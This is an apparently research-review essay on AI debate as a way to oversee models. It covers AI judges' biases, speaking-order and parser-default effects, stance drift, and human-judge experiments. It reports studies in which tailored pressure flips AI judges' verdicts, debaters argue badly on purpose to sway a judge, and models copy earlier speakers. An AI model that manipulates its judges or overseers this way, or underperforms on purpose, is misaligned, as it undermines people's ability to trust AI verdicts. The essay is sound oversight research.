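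Researchers could also ask the judge for its answer before the debate and report results separately for judges who initially agreed and disagreed with the debater, or use several judges with different beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records judges' beliefs beforehand.

The gap between quality and persuasion fits the sympathetic-judge explanation fairly well, because a judge that already agrees with one answer can choose it even when the other side's speeches are clearer and better supported. However, GPT-5-chat may have preferences of its own, and it compared single arguments taken out of their debates.

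This weakens the experiment's support for the central assumption of AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues interpret their results as support because debaters did better when they believed what they argued. But if they did better mostly because the judge shared their views, a debater that shares the judge's mistakes would have the same advantage.

### The second speaker's advantage

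In the sequential debates, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain. For each pair of models there were 290 debates, two for each question. If the speaking order made no difference, the second speaker should win about half of them, with a standard deviation of

√(290 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.5.

The expected number of wins is therefore 145, and about 95% of the time the count should fall between 128 and 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker's wins were far above this range. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so speaking order could have less effect.

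The calculation treats the 290 verdicts as independent, although there are two for each question. In the extreme case, if the second speaker always got the same result in both debates on a question, the standard deviation would rise to about 12 and the upper limit to about 169. A count far into the upper tail would still be strong evidence that something favoured the second speaker.

The speaking order may not explain the second speaker's advantage. The model that spoke first had chosen its side after reading about the fictional judge, so it often argued against its prior belief. The second speaker was left with the other side, which was often the one that the debaters, and probably Haiku, would have chosen themselves. In the exam example, a first speaker who reads that the judge admires rule-breakers might defend cheating, which leaves the second speaker with the easier case as well as the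 last word.

The first speaker also had to address its speeches to a fictional judge. An appeal to vengeance might persuade the vigilante in the description but put off a judge instructed to be objective.

Carro and colleagues argue that their swaps rule out an effect of the assigned side, because each model argued both sides and opened at least once. The swaps balance the models but not which side speaks first. They were also incomplete, because when two models chose opposite sides, the second debate repeated the same assignment. Assigning sides at random before fixing the speaking order would isolate the effect of speaking second.

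In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), model judges picked the second player as the winner 62% of the time on average. Human annotators picked the second player in 37% of debates and the first in 39%, and called the rest draws. But in the debates between a person and a model, the model went second, so the judges may have favoured the second player or machine-written text.

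### Debaters expect to win from either side

If models argue less persuasively against their prior beliefs, rule-setters might want to give a model assigned such a position a different motion or more time. Experiments on confidence suggest that models' own reports of a weak position would be of little use in deciding when to do this.

Researchers ran 60 three-round debates on six policy motions between ten leading models. After each round, they asked both debaters to bet privately, from 0 to 100, on their own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the bets should average about 50%. They averaged 72.9% at the start and 83% by the end.

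The increase in confidence is more worrying than the starting level, which might have been too high because neither debater had seen the other side's case. Both debaters then read the same speeches, and what helps one should hurt the other, so sensible updating should have moved their average confidence towards 50%.

A model that has just written three speeches as a determined advocate may stay in that role when asked for a number, so its bets may not reflect an assessment of the case. Either way, its confidence doesn't show which side had the weaker case. A model that took no part in the debate could instead read the transcript and estimate each side's chances, although its own prior belief could affect the estimate.

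### Persuading a copy of the same model

In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) gave both debaters and the judge the same prior belief by using copies of one model for all three roles. The judging copy first rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10. The other two copies then argued for and against the statement in a debate of four speeches, and the judging copy read the debate and rated its agreement again.

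Most of the statements came from the Political Compass Test. The researchers added some about conspiracy theories and some nonsensical ones, such as "Drawing circles is much healthier than drawing triangles". They tested eight models in English and several of those in Arabic or Chinese as well, for 14 combinations of model and language.

The average change in rating after a debate ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points across the 14 combinations. In 13 of them, the debate changed the rating more than rewording the statement did, so most of the models were responding to more than the wording of the question. Qwen models changed their ratings little, GPT-4 moderately, and Llama and Mistral models more. A case against a model's prior belief can therefore persuade a judge that shares the belief, but how often depends heavily on the model.

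Rennard and colleagues also ran debates in which they instructed the copy defending the original opinion to argue badly, with weaker arguments and stammering. If the judging copy weighed the quality of the arguments, a bad defence should have reduced support for that side. Ratings moved further than in the fair debates in nine of the 14 combinations, but less in the other five. GPT-4, for example, changed its ratings on social issues more after fair debates than after the lopsided ones.

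These results are mixed for fairness. A debater that secretly made less effort for one side could often change the verdict, though not reliably. A judge that barely reacts when one side stammers through its case is probably not paying much attention to either side.

Rennard and colleagues interpret a large shift in a model's opinion as a sign that it is less biased, because the opinion is less entrenched. A large shift can reflect openness to good arguments, but a judge that changes its mind about circles and triangles may just be suggestible. The second speaker always closed the debate, so speaking order could also account for some of the shift.

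Models also held their positions more firmly on sexual and moral questions than on economic ones. Twenty people who read some of GPT-4's debates were generally firmer than the models, and none of them changed their rating on abortion by even one point. They were easier to persuade about misinformation and nonsense. If a judge will not change their mind on a motion, the debater arguing against the judge's view has almost no chance of winning, however well they argue.

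### Drifting from the assigned side

The debaters so far have stayed on their assigned side, but models do not always manage this, and the strength of the position affects how well they do. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write short arguments on 112 debate topics originally collected for Project Debater. For each topic, they assigned one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A second copy of the model then read the argument and identified its position. The table shows how often the second copy named the assigned position for three of the models.

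| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 14.7% | 70.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2% | 59.9% | 80.0% | 16.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.7% | 67.4% | 67.5% | 64.2% | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 argues strong positions very well, but its case for a moderate one usually reads as extreme. Someone who asks it to defend a mild rent cap might get a speech that sounds like a call for strict rent control. In a debate, that speech would be easier for the opponent to attack and would misrepresent the person whose view the model was supposed to defend.

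The model reading the arguments causes part of the problem. In a small check, nine people read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written on whether the world should abandon AI. When the assigned position was "disagree", the model saw the arguments as extreme, but the people did not. The low figures for moderate positions therefore probably overstate how much the writing drifted from the assigned positions. The figures are still relevant to debates with AI judges, because the judge would misread the speeches in the same way.

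The same check found a much worse failure. When GPT-5.4 had to agree, though not strongly, that people should abandon AI, the human readers judged that all 20 of its arguments disagreed. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know why, and this was a single motion. The model may have been defending AI, but they also noticed that models often have trouble with negative wording, and that reversals were common on motions containing words such as "ban". Across all 112 topics and five positions, GPT-5.4 argued the wrong side only 1.8% of the time.

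A fairly simple change reduced the drift. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 59.3% to 77.5% when it was told to check each argument against the assigned position, as an impartial reviewer would, and given more time to reason. The check alone raised the score much less and made reversals of "agree" more common. The check and the extra reasoning are therefore best used together when a model has to defend a moderate position.

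Longer debates introduce another kind of drift, because each model reads and responds to the other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics between a supporting and an opposing model. Each model received a short list of reasons for its side. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about their position on a scale from 1 to 5.

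Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned. GPT models assigned to oppose a motion sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. When the models discussed the topics without assigned sides, Grok had also leaned towards support, while Claude Haiku had settled slightly below the midpoint. Some of a model's apparent consistency with its assigned side may therefore come from its usual leaning.

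The questionnaire measures the position a model reports, but a model could report a neutral position and still write a strong speech for its side. The speeches also changed, however. Ko and Geiping represented each speech as a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. They first recorded where each model's speeches fell when it debated a copy of itself, then measured how far they moved from there when it debated a different opponent.

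On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards where its opponent would have been, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Part of this movement was in style, as Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself and its opponents started doing the same. A weak debate performance may therefore partly reflect the opponent's influence, so a model should face several opponents before anyone concludes that it argues one side badly.

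Some models barely debated. When two copies of Nvidia's Nemotron argued opposite sides, their speeches sounded forceful, but another model scored them 0.84 out of 1 for agreement and only 0.03 for rebuttal. A judge would have little disagreement to decide in such a debate. Grok scored 0.12 for agreement and 0.19 for rebuttal.

These results are compatible with the rising confidence in the betting experiment, because a model can move towards its opponent's opinion and still expect to win. The experiments' rules on concessions also differ. Carro and colleagues forbade concessions and stopped after three rounds, so their experiment could not show whether a debater would eventually give up a position it didn't believe.

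Whether a debater should be allowed to concede depends on the purpose of the debate. De Wynter and Yuan had GPT-4 Turbo debate people under a formal dialogue model, a set of rules for which moves each player may make. Players could assert or withdraw a claim, ask whether a claim was true, challenge the other player to justify a claim, or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. GPT-4 Turbo began by identifying the person's view and taking the opposite side.

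Under the original rules, the model questioned almost every statement its opponent made, and the rules did not handle concessions adequately. The researchers limited the number of questions and specified how to concede. People then conceded in 10 of 28 debates, compared with 1 of 10 against ordinary ChatGPT. They rated their satisfaction with the debates at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for ordinary ChatGPT. The samples were small, and ordinary ChatGPT's instructions differed in more than the dialogue rules, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

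A rule for conceding points is useful when a discussion aims to help someone think through an opinion. It is riskier when a model represents a person, because a concession gives away part of that person's case. The rules can allow a debater to concede a factual error but still require it to defend its assigned position.

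## Experiments that vary the debate rules and the AI judge

A model that gives a balanced answer to a question may still pick a side when it judges arguments about the same question. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this with ten datasets of questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether Adam and Eve really existed. Five models each took four roles, and the instructions let them stay neutral in every one:

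- In the first role, the model answered the question itself and could say that it was debatable.
- In the second, it compared two short essays, one for each answer, and picked the better one or called a tie. Another copy of the same model had written both.
- In the third, it scored each essay separately from 0 to 10. Equal scores counted as neutral.
- In the fourth, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself and could again call a tie.

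The table shows how often each model was neutral, with all ten datasets counted equally.

| Model | Answering | Comparing essays | Scoring essays | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | under 1% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | under 1% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |
| Average | 70% | 6% | 39% | 33% |

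Neutrality means something slightly different in each column. A judge can think a question is open and still find one essay better, and its instructions were to compare the essays. Some ties are also accidental, because the judges scored essays out of ten and gave most of them high marks. The drop from 70% to 6% therefore overstates how much neutrality the models lost.

Some of the judges' reasoning went beyond the quality of the essays. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, the judges tended to choose "no". On political questions, such as whether to remove "In God We Trust" from American currency, they relied on constitutional precedent. A judge that reasons from precedent puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, even if the rules don't assign that burden to either side.

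Removing the option to be neutral also made a large difference. When Radharapu and colleagues dropped it from GPT-4o's instructions for answering questions, the model's share of neutral answers fell from 71% to 38% on average across nine of the datasets. The drop was small for matters of taste (97% to 89%) and well-known policy debates (94% to 78%), but large for questions with conflicting evidence online (85% to 31%). GPT-4o may have learned to be careful about familiar political controversies but not about disagreement in general.

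Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that debate judges tend to keep their initial stance. When they used other models as debaters, each judge's share of ties hardly changed. This is fairly weak evidence, because a judge could declare the same share of ties and still award the wins differently. Carro and colleagues' debates support the conclusion more directly, since their judge usually picked the same answer whichever model defended it.

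### Answering together or in turn

The order in which models speak can determine whether they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide who was to blame, with no assigned positions. Each model gave a verdict with reasons and could change it after reading the others' responses, so every model was both debater and judge. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

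In the simultaneous format, Claude and GPT agreed immediately on 66.1% of the disputes, eventually on 24.5% and never on 9.4%. Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of disputes, compared with 3.1% for GPT. When GPT debated Gemini, GPT changed its verdict in 0.6% of the 1,000 disputes, compared with 41.2% for Gemini.

GPT rarely changed its verdicts, which matters because they tended to favor the person telling the story. In the first round against Claude, GPT found that person not at fault in 78.8% of disputes, compared with 55.6% for Claude. When one model rarely changes its verdict and the other often does, they will usually agree on the first model's verdict, whether or not it had the better argument.

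In the sequential format, GPT behaved very differently. Nearly 90% of the debates ended in one round when Claude spoke first, compared with 40% when GPT did. The models, the disputes and the instructions about finding the correct verdict were the same.

The simultaneous format provides a baseline, because neither model could see the other's first verdict. They agreed on 66.1% of disputes in that format, so they disagreed on about 34%. With GPT second, they disagreed on only about 10%, so GPT seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in roughly 70% of the cases where it would have disagreed. With Claude second, they disagreed on 60%, which is more than when Claude could not see GPT's verdict, perhaps because Claude looked for something to add.

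Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two habits: repeating one's own earlier verdict, and copying a verdict that another model has just given in the same round. The second habit multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict by 9.20 for GPT, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. Suppose each model would have chosen "not at fault" half the time, which means odds of 1 to 1. After one earlier speaker has said "not at fault", the probabilities become

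GPT: 9.20 / (1 + 9.20) = 90%

Gemini: 5.21 / (1 + 5.21) = 84%

Claude: 1.03 / (1 + 1.03) = 51%.

GPT was also the most likely of the three to repeat its own earlier verdict. It was therefore easily influenced before it gave a verdict but tended to keep that verdict afterward, and the format determined which tendency appeared.

When all three models spoke in turn, almost every dispute ended in agreement. But GPT steered more than 70% of the disputes to "not at fault" when it spoke first and Claude third, and the effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A user might take a unanimous verdict from three AI arbitrators as strong evidence, although another speaking order could have produced a different one.

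Changing the instructions did not remove these differences. When the researchers gave agreement the same priority as correctness, all the models changed their verdicts more often, but they did not agree more often. GPT remained the least flexible. Other models may behave differently. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was about as inflexible as GPT but showed no tendency to copy earlier speakers. The researchers ran each experiment once, on models that have since been replaced, so the size of the order effect in current models is unknown.

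### When an AI controls who speaks

Some protocols also let a model decide the speaking order. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared four protocols in which three fairly small models forecast how news events would affect American inflation. Each protocol had two rounds and ran 100 times, on 20 events. The study measured consensus as the fall in the variance of the models' forecasts:

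consensus = 1 − (variance in the last round / variance in the first round),

with negative values counted as zero.

| Protocol | How it worked | Average consensus |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | No model saw another's speeches | 0.325 |
| Cross-round | Models saw the speeches from the previous round | 0.359 |
| Within-round | Models saw earlier speeches from the same round | 0.434 |
| Rank-adaptive | As cross-round, but an AI judge ranked the speakers, and its ranking influenced the next speaking order and silenced the lowest-ranked | 0.647 |

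Models that never read each other's work still scored 0.325, so much of the measured consensus occurs without any debate. Only the rank-adaptive protocol scored significantly higher than that baseline.

The protocol that silences the lowest-ranked speaker may raise the consensus score by dropping a forecast rather than by persuading any of the models. Suppose the three models forecast 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%, and the judge silences the third. If its forecast is left out of the last round and the other two repeat theirs, the consensus score is above 0.97, although no model has changed its forecast. Zargari Marandi recommends the protocol for cases where consensus is the priority, but in a dispute between tenants and landlords, it could remove one side entirely.

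The judge with this power was a 7-billion-parameter model. Before the main run, Zargari Marandi tested it on five pairs of comments, each including one that was plainly irrelevant, such as a remark about holiday photos. It passed all five, but this does not show that it could rank two serious arguments fairly. The study also did not measure whether the forecasts were accurate or which arguments won.

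*Meta-Moderator* (2026) lets a model decide when a debate stops and what its answer is. Training rewards the model when the final answer is correct. This works for questions with known answers, but disputes about values have no correct answer to reward. The stopping point can also favour one side, because in a sequential debate whoever has just spoken gets the last word.

### The default that voted for A

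Software can also favour a side through an unannounced rule. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited AI judges on four sets of questions that people had already judged. In one experiment, two models discussed which of two answers, A or B, was better, for up to three rounds of rebuttal. The discussion seemed to help. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B was paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the accuracy of the recorded decisions rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first and last rounds.

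The models wrote their verdicts as text, which software then searched for the letter A or B. If the software could not read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for A. If it could not read a later verdict, it kept the previous one. Yang and colleagues had not saved the original text or a record of which verdicts were unreadable, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion. They reported the problem and declined to treat the result as evidence that debate works.

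A default like this can produce an apparent improvement on its own. Suppose the correct answer is A half the time, the parser fails on 40% of first-round verdicts, and the judge is right 80% of the time when its verdict is readable. The recorded accuracy in the first round is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%.

If every verdict in the next round is readable and the judge is still right 80% of the time, recorded accuracy rises by 12 points even though the discussion has not improved the judge's decisions.

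The same default would be more serious in a real dispute. Suppose a judge reads many rent disputes with the tenant always listed as A. It favours each side equally often, but 20% of its verdicts are unreadable. Tenants then win

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of cases.

The errors may also be concentrated in the closest cases. The judge is likely to write a plain "A" or "B" when one side is clearly right, but it may write a paragraph that the parser cannot classify when both sides have merit. If so, the software would decide most of the close cases in the tenant's favor. The landlord would in effect have the burden of proof, and neither party could object because the rule appears only in the code.

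The software could easily use a better default, such as asking the judge again, recording the verdict as missing or sending the case to a person. Recording a tie would be less suitable because it would mix software failures with cases the judge rated as evenly balanced.

The audit also found more familiar biases. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. Adding harmless filler to an answer affected 54.7% of the small model's verdicts and about 13% of MiniMax's. The stronger judges were less biased, but answer order still changed enough of their verdicts that a losing party could reasonably complain.

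### How far arguments move a verdict

A fair judge should change its verdict when the arguments change, but not when only their presentation does. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested the first part in *MILLSTONE*, using 107 disputed issues from ProCon, a website that collects arguments on both sides of public debates. They asked models neutrally worded questions and showed them no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. People wrote all the arguments.

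Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues. When it read only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and when it read only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. With three arguments for removal and one against, it supported removal 93.3% of the time. With three against and one for, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time, so a three-to-one advantage helped the case for removal much more than the case against.

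Adding a single argument could greatly change a model's answers. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. After Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument in favour, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved the answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points. This is a good reason to let both sides speak, but it also means that whoever sets the rules can change a verdict by excluding one argument or by making speeches too short to include it.

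The average effect was smaller than in these examples. Triedman and Shmatikov call all the models open-minded, but the five models they tested on every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1 on their 100-point scale. The scale counts a shift only if it changes the majority answer, and it gives the most weight to changes caused by balanced arguments. A model would score 33 if it always started completely on one side, switched whenever most of the arguments opposed it, and didn't move when they were balanced. The five models were therefore much less movable than that, although the scale ignores large shifts that leave the majority answer unchanged.

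Before reading any arguments, all five models favoured the "pro" side on most issues, with shares between 57.7% and 78.8%. This may partly reflect which positions ProCon labels "pro". But if it reflects a preference for agreeing, the side defending the motion would start ahead.

Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side when given no arguments, including in 83.3% of its answers on gun control. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. A developer who tests only whether a model volunteers political opinions could therefore miss how readily it gives a verdict after a debate.

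Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested how the presentation of arguments affects models' answers. Five models answered questions on 30 historical, political and religious topics, first without arguments and then with arguments for one side. The questions called for a "yes"/"no" or an "I agree"/"I disagree" answer. The arguments appeared either as a block of text or as a dialogue written as if the model had already accepted each one. The table shows the number of topics on which gpt-oss-120b switched to the side argued for.

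| Question format | Block of text | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Agree or disagree | 11 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The arguments were the same in every condition. With the dialogue format, a rule-setter could encourage the model to resist one-sided arguments by asking for yes or no, or to give in to them by asking whether it agreed. The pattern varied between models, so nobody could safely predict the effect on a new judge without testing it.

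Across all five models, most opinions that began as negative or neutral stayed that way. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for other topics, the replacements had less effect, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to the arguments' content.

### Verdicts under pressure

A party may also dispute the judge's verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), another study from Meta, gave nine models 14 grading tasks and then challenged their verdicts. Most of the tasks concerned harmful content or text written by AI, but four involved grading political answers for hedging or refusals.

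Asking the judge again, adding irrelevant characters or reversing the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Fixed challenges, such as an expression of doubt or an invented report that other reviewers disagreed, changed 25–71% of verdicts. Challenges that a second model tailored to the judge's replies changed 62–91%. Measured at the tenth challenge alone, tailored challenges had changed 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and 44.5% of ratings on a five-point scale.

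These rates probably exaggerate how often an ordinary verdict would change, because the researchers chose borderline cases. In one comparison, fixed challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often in a natural sample, while tailored challenges had almost the same effect.

A judge can give consistent answers and still yield to pressure. On average across the tests with repeated questions, irrelevant characters and reversed arguments, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts, the fewest of any model, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Consistency tests like these are therefore a poor guide to how a judge will behave when people can argue with its decisions.

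When judges changed their verdicts, they moved away from the right answer 56–63% of the time under fixed challenges and 70% of the time under tailored ones. The researchers attribute this to judges giving in too easily, but a judge that changed its mind at random could produce similar numbers. If it starts out right on 65% of yes-or-no questions, 65% of its random changes will be from right to wrong. The result shows that giving in lowers accuracy, but not that bad arguments persuade these judges better than good ones.

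An arbiter could reduce this risk by committing to its verdict before the parties can respond and sending any appeal to a different judge. The appeal judge would need the original arguments as well as the complaint, or it would see only the losing side's case.

### Which safeguards the results support

The experiments support five safeguards, each of which leaves part of the problem unsolved.

| Safeguard | Supporting result | Remaining problem |
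|---|---|---|
| Side swap | Reversing the order of two answers changed about 12–32% of verdicts in the audit by Yang and colleagues | One dispute may end with a win for each side |
| Simultaneous speeches | Speaking order moved one-round agreement between 40% and about 90% in the study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen | A model that never changes its verdict can still dominate |
| Explicit tie option | GPT-4o gave fewer neutral answers without one in the tests by Radharapu and colleagues | Judges comparing essays had the option and rarely used it |
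| Several different judges | Disagreement between judges predicted unstable verdicts in *Jagged Judges* | Judges can share the same mistakes |
| Logged verdicts | Yang and colleagues could not separate the effect of discussion from that of the default | Somebody has to check the log |

If each side wins once when the sides are swapped, the report should say that the order decided the case. The rule-setter should say beforehand how such a split will be resolved, such as by declaring a tie or asking a human to decide. Otherwise whoever reads the two results can choose between them. *CRAwDAD* (2025) drew lots for the speaking order in debates on causal reasoning. This takes less computation than running the debate twice, but a party in a single dispute can still draw the less favorable position.

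Models that speak simultaneously can still respond to each other in a later round. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) compared groups of AI voters who voted once with groups who voted, saw the result and voted again. The voters held different pieces of information, and the groups with two rounds more often reached the decision that a fully informed majority would have made. A panel of AI judges could likewise record their first verdicts separately, exchange reasons and then vote again. Researchers could then check the log to see which judges changed their verdicts and what they had read beforehand. They cannot do this in a sequential format for a model that never gave an independent verdict.

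A tie option would be more useful if the judge decided separately which side argued better and whether the arguments settle the issue. A judge could then find that the landlords argued better and still report that the debate did not settle whether to cap rents.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times, its errors were highly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the votes of n judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

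n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.95, typical of the Qwen3 juries in one test, five votes are equivalent to 5 / 4.8, or about 1.04, independent votes. At 0.7, near the top of the range for MiniMax, they are equivalent to about 1.3. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Using different judges may be more useful as a warning that a verdict could change. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models before any challenge best predicted which verdicts would later change. Its correlation with later changes averaged 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for asking one judge repeatedly and 0.37 for reversing the arguments. An arbiter could therefore send split decisions to a person, though unanimous judges may still share a blind spot.

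The judges should also differ from the debaters. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favour their own output even when the criteria are objective. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written the answer themselves. Using several judges reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. If copies of one model argue both sides, the bias should roughly cancel. The bias is a greater danger when each party brings its own AI advocate and one of them comes from the same company as the judge.

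### Rules written by a model

People wrote the rules in all of these experiments, even where a model then decided who could speak or when to stop. No published experiment appears to have asked a model to write debate rules and then tested whether those rules favoured one side. The results therefore show how rules can affect an outcome, but not which rules a model would choose.

The nearest evidence comes from simulations of activities other than debate. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents that shared a fishery discussed possible laws, wrote them as short programs and voted on them. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted them down, so they could evidently write a workable rule without being willing to accept its consequences.

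In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model reviews the lawsuits in a simulated society and adds, changes or removes laws when existing ones seem to protect the agents poorly. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules for a survival game, and the first two were to avoid elimination and to cooperate with teammates. Neither task required the model to be fair to two parties arguing under its rules.

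Other work lets a model set the agenda but not the rules. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), one model makes the only final offer to three representatives, who then vote under a majority or unanimity rule that the researchers fixed. The model is in a similar position to the proposer in agenda theory, who can take advantage of voters when rejecting the offer would leave them with a bad outcome.

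Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by describing the Mill Lane dispute to a model many times, changing which side they mention first and which side asks for help, and having it write the rules each time. They could count how often the default, the burden of proof and the last word go to the parents or to the shopkeepers, and compare these counts with the model's prior belief about the closure. Running debates under each set of rules, with the same debaters and judge, would show whether rules that favor one side change who wins.

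## Experiments with human judges and audiences

Most of the judges so far have been language models. But Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, and people would have to accept the verdict in an ordinary dispute, so it matters whether debate helps people too.

The early successes came from debates in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, two people argued about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read, and could show the judge only short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, but the two formats did equally well when GPT-4 did the arguing. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also hid the text from judges, but used language models as debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's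 human judges were up to 88% accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges instead of humans. These judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. They were also more accurate after debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed.

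### Correcting mistaken judges

Unlike those readers of unfamiliar stories, judges in a real dispute usually start with an opinion, which may be wrong. Two later experiments recorded people's opinions before and after the debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and a larger team chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and pictures of black holes. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants. Roughly half began with the wrong general idea about their topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each side had three simultaneous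 turns of at most 100 words. Neither debater had a hidden text to draw on, so their only advantage over the judge was what they had learned in training.

The team also told each debater to argue consistently with the general belief behind its statement. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. A model trained to be truthful might defend the false statement by reading it loosely, admit that Concorde flew, and end up agreeing with its opponent, leaving the judge nothing to decide. The instruction required the false side to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. This kept the two sides in disagreement, but it may also have made the false side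 easier to beat, since it is harder to explain away Concorde than to defend an ambiguous sentence about research funding.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 41.3% were right at first and 57.6% at the end. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Its final accuracy was nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could produce in groups this small.

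Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 Americans who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them, and asked both groups to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

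The totals from the two experiments make it possible to work out how often judges changed their minds in each direction.

| Subject | Format | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical topics | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technical topics | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
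| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both experiments, debate did better than consultancy because it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. It corrected no more mistaken judges than consultancy did. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer, but a judge who hears only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer hears no defence of the right one.

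The same protection makes mistaken judges harder to correct. In the COVID-19 experiment, a consultant arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. Debate persuaded only 45%, probably because those judges also heard a case for what they already believed.

Consultancy also does badly partly by design, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and most models in everyday use are right more than half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If a consultant is right with probability q, the judges' expected accuracy is therefore

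0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

This equals debate's 70% when q is about 0.7. If people responded in the same way elsewhere, they would do better with a single adviser than with a debate only if the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Someone who has no idea how reliable the adviser is has a good reason to prefer the debate.

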